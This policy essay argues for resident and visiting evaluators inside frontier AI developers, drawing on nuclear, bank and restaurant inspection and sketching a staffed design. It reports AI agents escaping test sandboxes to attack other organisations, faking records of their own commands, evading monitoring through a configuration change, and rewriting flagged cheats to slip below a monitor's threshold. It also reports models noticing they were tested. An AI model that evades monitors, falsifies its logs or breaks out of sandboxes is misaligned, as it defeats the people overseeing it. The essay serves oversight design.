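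The studies of restaurants, medical devices and suppliers' factories provide somewhat weaker evidence than the natural experiments because nobody assigned the inspectors at random. They do cover thousands of inspections and adjust for many differences. In all of them, returning inspectors recorded fewer problems, or missed more, than newcomers did. None of the studies involved an inspector who worked at one site all year.

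Most evidence about resident inspectors comes from single cases and the testimony of people involved. Davis-Besse, the weekly reports from Los Alamos and the recordings from the New York Fed show what can happen but not how often. The evidence from AI companies is even thinner. Rein and Kaufman describe their work at OpenAI as a pilot, and the main public accounts of such exercises come from the evaluators or the companies that let them in.

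The claim that residents catch brief faults better than auditors therefore rests on the arithmetic, King's twelve White findings and some plausible examples. The NRC could test this claim with its existing records. In 2022, resident staffing at 14 of 54 reactor sites fell below the agency's 90 per cent target. If short-lived faults went unnoticed for longer at those sites than at the other 40, that would be direct evidence for resident inspection. However, sites that struggle to attract inspectors may be unusual in other ways.

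## Placing overseers in AI training and deployment teams

A developer of frontier models, the most capable current AI models, changes its systems far more often than a nuclear plant changes its pipes. It may be training one model while its engineers use another, unreleased model to write their code. Much of this work leaves a digital record, which ought to help auditors. But some of the record goes missing, and some mistakes cause harm before an auditor could read about them.

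### What can happen between two audits

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, and a mistake in the reward can teach a model something nobody intended. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, reports that a configuration error at Anthropic let a model's written reasoning affect its reward in 8 per cent of training episodes. Developers rely on that reasoning to see what a model is trying to do, and a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to make it look good. An auditor who arrived six months later might find the error in the files, but the company would already have trained the model with the error in place.

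Some warning signs appear during training and then vanish. During part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, the rate at which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2 per cent to more than 20 per cent. A model can also reason openly about deceiving its developers partway through training, then later stop writing such thoughts down or phrase them innocently. Tests of the finished model would then find nothing. Auditors could still test checkpoints saved during training, so requiring developers to keep one from every week would give visiting auditors some of the evidence available to a resident inspector.

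Auditors who come only before a release also miss internal deployment between audits, and some models are never released. Agents that work inside the company often have fewer restrictions than the public version, and some can access model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or start training runs.

Safeguards also lapse, sometimes because someone decided they need not apply. OpenAI's monitors for reading models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's monitoring missed agents that other agents had launched, until METR noticed. Anthropic has also occasionally changed the filters that decide which warnings to pass on, without testing whether the new filters caught as much. Small decisions and oversights like these are easy to forget by the next audit.

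Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models undergoing cybersecurity tests reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and got into other organisations' systems. Some of the company's incidents went undetected at first. Even a full investigation afterwards has gaps. In the Hugging Face case, about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and agents had used techniques for faking the record of their own commands in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research reviewed. The system under inspection at an AI developer can therefore falsify the record itself, as workers at Boeing did when they recorded a repair that they had not made.

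### What to watch

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators must settle: what to examine, how to gather information, how long to stay, when to come, on what terms, what to publish and whom to alert. They recommend starting with three subjects. Evaluators would check whether monitoring covers the agents that could do serious harm and whether people act on its warnings. They would also try to get past the limits on what agents can access. Finally, they would test whether models remain aligned from early training to deployment, and whether today's methods are likely to work on the next, more capable models.

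*Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives a method for turning such subjects into tests. The developer must be able to make four claims, which outside evaluators then try to verify or refute. Apollo is testing these claims at OpenAI. Miles Brundage and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2020, that independent auditors should get secure, privileged access to confidential information so that they could check what AI companies say. The table suggests how residents and visiting auditors might divide the work.

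| Developer's claim | Residents, all year | Visiting auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Check changes to rewards and sample training tasks before use | Test saved checkpoints and compare them with other developers' |
| Strong tests find no tendency to subvert | See which tests staff drop, and why | Write and run their own tests |
| No model attempted it in internal use | Read random transcripts and chase warnings | Recheck warnings that staff dismissed |
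| Staff would detect subversive reasoning | Plant harmless examples and see who notices | Recalculate the developer's detection rates |

Clean transcripts can't prove the claim about internal use, however many there are, because a single contrary one could refute it. Detection rates also depend on how the monitor is tested. Anthropic's monitoring of training caught about 90 per cent of a set of known cheats. When researchers had a model repeatedly rewrite the detected cheats while it could read the monitor's reasoning, about 40 per cent of those tested fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers that condition unrealistically hard. An outside evaluator should decide which result is the better guide to a future model, because the developer has an obvious reason to prefer the 90 per cent figure.

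A method that starts from the developer's claims can miss problems those claims don't cover. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, for example, nobody had made a claim about rust under the reactor's insulation. Resident inspectors therefore need some time each week to pursue their own questions.

### Systems, meetings and people

Evaluators can test systems directly, question staff or read documents, and Charnock and colleagues think most assessments need all three. At Anthropic, METR's evaluator found that changing one setting on a computer made an agent's activity appear to come from a different program, so the monitoring skipped it. METR thought the flaw would be very hard to guess without knowing the company's infrastructure. An auditor who read only a description of the monitoring could have missed the flaw.

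Access to meetings matters because that is where people decide to start using a model internally or to exempt a test from monitoring. The DNFSB's staff lost much of their early warning when the NNSA shut them out of its calls and schedules. Access to internal chat channels is useful for similar reasons, though staff who know that an evaluator is reading may move to other channels. Residents can reduce this by becoming useful for staff to talk to, but that takes months and brings them closer to the people they are meant to judge.

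Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They say the developer should grant further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the evaluators that reason. This specifies which employees "employee-like" refers to, but if a company withholds information about a training run from its risk team, evaluators with the same access as that team won't have it either.

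The failures of bank supervision support the objection in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Apollo Research adds that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. An agreement therefore needs to specify which decisions must wait for the evaluators' view, as well as which systems they can open.

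### Does a resident need a desk?

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with focused investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Where that isn't yet possible, they would accept repeated reviews, each lasting until the evaluators have answered agreed questions. A fixed three-week visit is easier to plan but can end just as the evaluators find something worth investigating.

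Wills also proposes year-round oversight, but by public officials. A law would forbid companies from training models above a computing-power threshold unless they accepted supervision. Officials would start with regular reports, ask for more information when something worried them and sit in on some internal meetings. They could delay a release and, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

Some supporters of this kind of supervision do not think overseers need to be permanently based at an AI developer, since most of its work is on its servers. They would have a team follow one company all year and visit its offices only for tests that need the model's weights or internal workings.

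That argument is strong for finding faults, but security is the better reason to station an evaluator at an AI company. Remote evaluators need credentials that work over the internet, and stolen credentials are among the most common ways for attackers to get into a system. An evaluator on site can use the company's own devices in a room that nobody can copy files out of. A resident evaluator can also make unannounced checks more easily, because they already have a badge, whereas a visiting team first needs vetting, laptops and supervision.

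Having overseers inside the company also matters when oversight relies on triggers, such as a new model, a change to monitoring or an incident. Outsiders often can't see these events and depend on the company to report them, but residents may notice them directly.

### Who sends them, and who pays

Many people who want outside overseers in AI companies do not want them to be government officials. The government has few staff who could do the work, and several departments are competing to run AI policy, so a team built in one could lose its role if another won. Nonprofits such as METR already know the companies' systems and staff. Some people also dislike having political appointees in private companies. People who favor third parties want them to inspect the companies, while the government decides when to send them in and how to act on their findings.

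This could start quickly, but it separates information from the power to act, and Wills wants to keep the two together. A warning would have to pass from an evaluator to an evaluation organisation and then to whichever official was responsible at the time. At Davis-Besse, a warning got lost between the resident inspectors and a regional office of the same agency. Third parties would need a named official who had to reply to their warnings by a fixed date.

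A more ambitious plan would have rival governments inspect each other's AI companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) describes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would enter the other country's leading companies to verify an agreed slowdown. They would have read-only access to communications, work logs, code and records of computing use, which AI systems would help them read. They could also enter data centres and question employees. The inspectors could look for unapproved training runs, or check that AI agents were not designing their own successors without human involvement. Satellite images, electricity use and records of chip production would help to find projects hidden elsewhere.

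Inspectors from a rival state have little reason to favor the host, so the plan deals well with capture, but it protects secrets less well. According to the plan, states can already steal most secrets through hacking, bribery or staff who change jobs. But theft is slow and gets only some of the secrets, whereas inspectors allowed to read everything would get them all quickly. The plan's precedent is the two decades in which Americans and Russians counted warheads at each other's bases. Counting a warhead reveals much less about how to build one than reading a company's code reveals about its models. Both governments would have to want the slowdown more than they feared losing their lead.

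So far, AI developers have chosen their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture alongside METR, and requires evaluators to have expertise and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns more broadly that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

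Evaluators differ on whether to accept payment from the companies they evaluate. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its review. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally charges clients the market price, because a field that depends on donations may stay small. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result, as well as other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and it keeps staff with a financial interest off the work.

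Unlike the Gujarat trial, neither set of rules changes who chooses the evaluator. A levy on all frontier developers could pay for evaluators, and a body independent of the developers could assign them. A developer could object to an evaluator on security grounds, but it should have to give reasons, and the body should decide.

### Rotation, publication and escalation

Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators rotate between reviews and wait a while before joining a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors. They doubt that a ban on everyone with past ties to the companies would work, because few people have the skills. If there are too few evaluators to rotate, colleagues who are not stationed at the developer could review the findings.

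If the restaurant inspections are a guide, regularly bringing in new overseers matters more than strictly limiting how long each one stays. Replacing part of the team each year would do this without losing everyone who understands the systems.

Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive material, but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepted, with a timetable. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer stop publication as long as the public learned that the review had happened. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would also remove the reports that outsiders most need, and Charnock and colleagues ultimately favour a guarantee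 against it.

Evaluators would first raise a concern with a named senior employee responsible for safety. If that person failed to resolve it, the concern would go to the board or an equivalent body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and in the most serious cases to the government. This sequence is sensible but has no deadlines, and findings can stay open, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. Each step needs a deadline after which the concern moves up automatically, so that the evaluator doesn't have to confront the company to escalate it.

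### Secrets, scarce expertise and capture

Evaluators on site will overhear technical information that would be very valuable to a competitor. The usual protections include having evaluators work on company devices, logging what each one opens, barring them from taking copies off site, and requiring a cooling-off period before they join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator under such rules could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

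Developers also worry that a court could make them hand over an evaluator's notes, as a US court once made Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, a company that lets evaluators in takes on a legal risk that its more secretive competitors avoid. This is one of the better arguments for making assessments compulsory.

The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Each person stationed at a developer is unavailable to test models elsewhere, and the companies can pay far more. Wills hopes that some people will accept less money for the chance to make decisions that matter. That seems plausible for a few dozen people, but not for the hundreds that nuclear and bank inspection require. AI systems can help with the reading, but METR and Redwood had trouble with an AI-written summary at OpenAI. An overseer that uses the developer's own model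 to read also depends on the developer in a new way.

No rule removes capture. Having an independent body choose and pay the evaluators addresses material capture. The most useful measure against cultural capture is probably a second team that checks the first team's work.

### What the law requires now

Illinois comes closest to requiring an audit. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Each year they must also retain an independent third party to audit their compliance with that part of the law. The developer evidently hires the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, and the audit tests compliance with the law's requirements, a narrower question than whether the models are safe.

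For the period between audits, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. They must summarize any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified independent evaluators test their models. None of these rules puts an overseer inside a company all year.

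Johnson (2026) reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. A few states, including California, have taken up schemes in which private verification organisations check developers.

At the federal level, companies have pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the pledge is not law. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, refers to an imminent risk of catastrophic harm. If the bill passed, that phrase could give evaluators a federal threshold for calling on the government to intervene, which the state laws lack. Some supporters of third-party oversight see the bill as a good basis but doubted in the autumn that Congress would act soon. They would have the White House ask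 companies to admit evaluators in the meantime. Companies might well comply, but the next administration could easily drop the request.

### A worked design for one developer

A hypothetical developer has 3,000 employees and does one large training run at a time. A law sets up an inspection office, which charges all frontier developers a levy and sends six resident inspectors to this one. Apollo's team at OpenAI was the same size but did not stay. Two residents follow training, two follow the company's internal agents and how it monitors them, one tests security controls, and one leads the team and handles incidents. Two analysts at the office's headquarters compare what residents see at different developers. Each resident serves two years, and the office replaces three of the six each year.

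At 40 hours each, the six have 240 hours a week.

| Work | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Changes to the training run, and samples of its tasks | 50 |
| Tests of monitors, sandboxes and agents' permissions | 50 |
| Transcripts, warnings and exemptions from monitoring | 50 |
| Meetings | 25 |
| Conversations with staff | 20 |
| Checks on whether earlier faults are still fixed | 25 |
| Writing, and calls with headquarters | 20 |

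The access list would be this:

- Read-only access to the training run's settings, change log, rewards and tasks, and to every saved checkpoint.
- Transcripts of internal agents, the monitors' instructions and warnings, and the records of who granted an agent more permissions.
- A copy of the monitors and sandboxes to attack at will, and permission to test the live ones after telling one security officer.
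- A seat at the weekly training review, at incident reviews and at any meeting that could approve internal deployment or waive a safeguard.
- Private conversations with any employee, and the chat channels that cover these subjects.
- No customer data, personnel files or commercial negotiations, unless an incident involves them.

The developer must also give the residents 24 hours' notice before it changes how it rewards a model, uses a new model internally for the first time or exempts anything from monitoring. In an emergency it can act first and explain the same day. These notices are more useful to the residents than many hours of searching.

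Residents can also read a random sample of the transcripts that staff never see. Suppose the monitors flag 2,000 transcripts a week, staff read 400, and automatic filters discard the other 1,600. The residents read 100 of the discarded ones at 15 minutes each, which takes 25 hours. If 32 of the discarded transcripts (2 per cent) contain something serious, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 87 per cent. If only one does, the chance is about 6 per cent. If there is one such transcript every week, the residents have about a 57 per cent chance of finding at least one in a 13-week quarter.

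An auditor who drew the same 1,300 transcripts from the files a year later would have the same chance of finding the problem, if the files were complete. The residents' advantage is that they would find it while the company was still using the model.

A sample also helps only if the reader knows what to look for. The reward error at Anthropic affected 8 per cent of episodes, so a random sample of 50 would include at least one affected episode about 98 per cent of the time. But a resident who read the model's answers without checking what had gone into the reward would pass all 50.

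When the residents find something, the following deadlines apply.

| Concern | Who hears, and when | Time to fix it | If the developer misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent is outside its limits or tampering with monitoring | Safety chief and inspection office, within an hour | 24 hours to contain it | The office orders a pause of that activity |
| A gap in safeguards for training or model weights | Safety chief, the same day | 7 days | Board on day 8; the office may order a pause from day 14 |
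| A refusal of access | Safety chief, the same day | 3 days to grant it or give written reasons | Board on day 4; the office decides by day 10 |
| Anything less serious | The responsible team, weekly | 60 days | The next quarterly public report names it |

A seven-day deadline is not harsh, given that Anthropic took less than a day to start monitoring the agents it had missed. A pause would cover only the activity in question, such as one group of agents, because an office whose only power was to stop the whole company would rarely use it.

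Once a year, a team of five from a different organisation visits the developer for four weeks. The inspection office, not the developer, chooses the organisation. The team spends half its time on one subject that needs in-depth study, such as whether the developer's alignment methods will still work on its next model. It also compares the developer with others it has audited.

The other half goes to checking the residents' work. If the residents cleared 200 items that year, the auditors recheck a random 40, the same share that back-checkers repeated in Gujarat. If the residents had wrongly cleared one item in ten, the auditors would expect to find about four errors. They also read every finding that the team drafted and then dropped, which GAO could not always do at the OCC. Before arriving, they ask two people at the developer to plant a few harmless faults, then check how many the residents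 noticed. They publish the results, including any faults the residents missed.

Eight full-time staff at $600,000 each, including overheads, would cost $4.8 million a year. Four exercises a year on the scale of the $400,000 AI-assisted reading at OpenAI would add $1.6 million. The audit, with preparation and writing, would take about 40 weeks of one person's time, or roughly $500,000. This brings the total to just under $7 million, and the developer would bear further costs in staff time and security. These are guesses, but the amount is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. OpenAI also reported great cost and delay to its research after the Hugging Face attack.

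Recruiting enough specialists may be harder than funding them. Five such developers would need 40 specialists all year, in addition to the auditors, whereas the 2026 pilots whose team sizes are known used one to six people each. An office that started with two residents at each developer could still cover notices, meetings and conversations with staff, and leave most of the testing to visitors.

### When the government runs the project

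If the US government took over this developer, or built its own project to train frontier models, the same six residents would be overseeing the government, which decides who gets a security clearance, what counts as secret and what the public may read. It might also pay their salaries and appoint their superiors.

Clearances would be the first obstacle. In the most secure American facilities, visitors give up their phones and laptops. Uncleared people must have a cleared escort at all times, so an uncleared resident could never talk to an employee alone. Even under a treaty, states approve each IAEA nuclear inspector, can send their own people along, and limit routine inspections to agreed points. A government project could keep out a troublesome inspector without refusing access, by taking a year to process the paperwork.

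Classification could also keep overseers' reports from the public. The US government has already kept a framework for evaluating frontier models secret. After the group Protect Democracy sued for it, officials released 132 pages of records, which revealed very little according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Some secrecy would be right, since instructions for defeating a monitor or details of a model's cyber abilities could help an enemy. But officials could also classify a report because it embarrassed them, and newspapers couldn't tell which reason applied.

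Outside nonprofits would find it difficult to oversee a government AI project, because an evaluator who depends on the government for a contract and a clearance could lose both after one unwelcome report and be unable to explain why. Permanent staff of an independent agency are a better choice than contractors for such a project, though contractors may be quicker to put in place at a private company.

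A voluntary agreement would be worth little here, because the party that could break it would also judge whether it had. The DNFSB had an agreement and a statute, and DOE's refusals show that even a statute needs to close off the usual ways round it. At least these terms belong in law:

| Term | At a private developer | In a government project, by statute |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Contract, with the inspection office settling disputes | The overseer decides what it needs; no answer in 10 days counts as a refusal, and Congress hears of it automatically |
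| Clearances | Company vetting | A decision within 90 days by an agency outside the project, with reasons and a right of appeal |
| Publication | Narrow redactions by the company | A classified report to Congress each quarter and a public version within 30 days; an outside panel reviews disputed cuts |
| Power to act | The office can order a pause | The overseer can pause an activity for 14 days; only the head of the department can lift the pause early, in writing, with a copy to Congress |
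| Staff who speak up | Protection from retaliation in the contract | Talking to a cleared overseer is always a lawful disclosure |
| Appointments and money | Levy on developers | Members stay until successors arrive, residents keep their powers without a quorum, and funding covers several years |

The President would probably contest some of this as an intrusion on executive power, especially the pause. A weaker version, in which the overseer can only demand that the department head sign a written decision to continue, would at least make one person answerable for that decision. The disclosure rule matters as much, because staff on a secret project could be prosecuted as well as fired if they talk to the wrong person.

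Congress would still have to respond to any refusal that reached it, and in the DNFSB's case it had not done so by December 2026. The law could rely less on Congress's attention by tying the project's funding to access. For example, if the project refused an overseer's request for 30 days, it could keep running its existing models but could not spend money on starting a new training run until the dispute ended.
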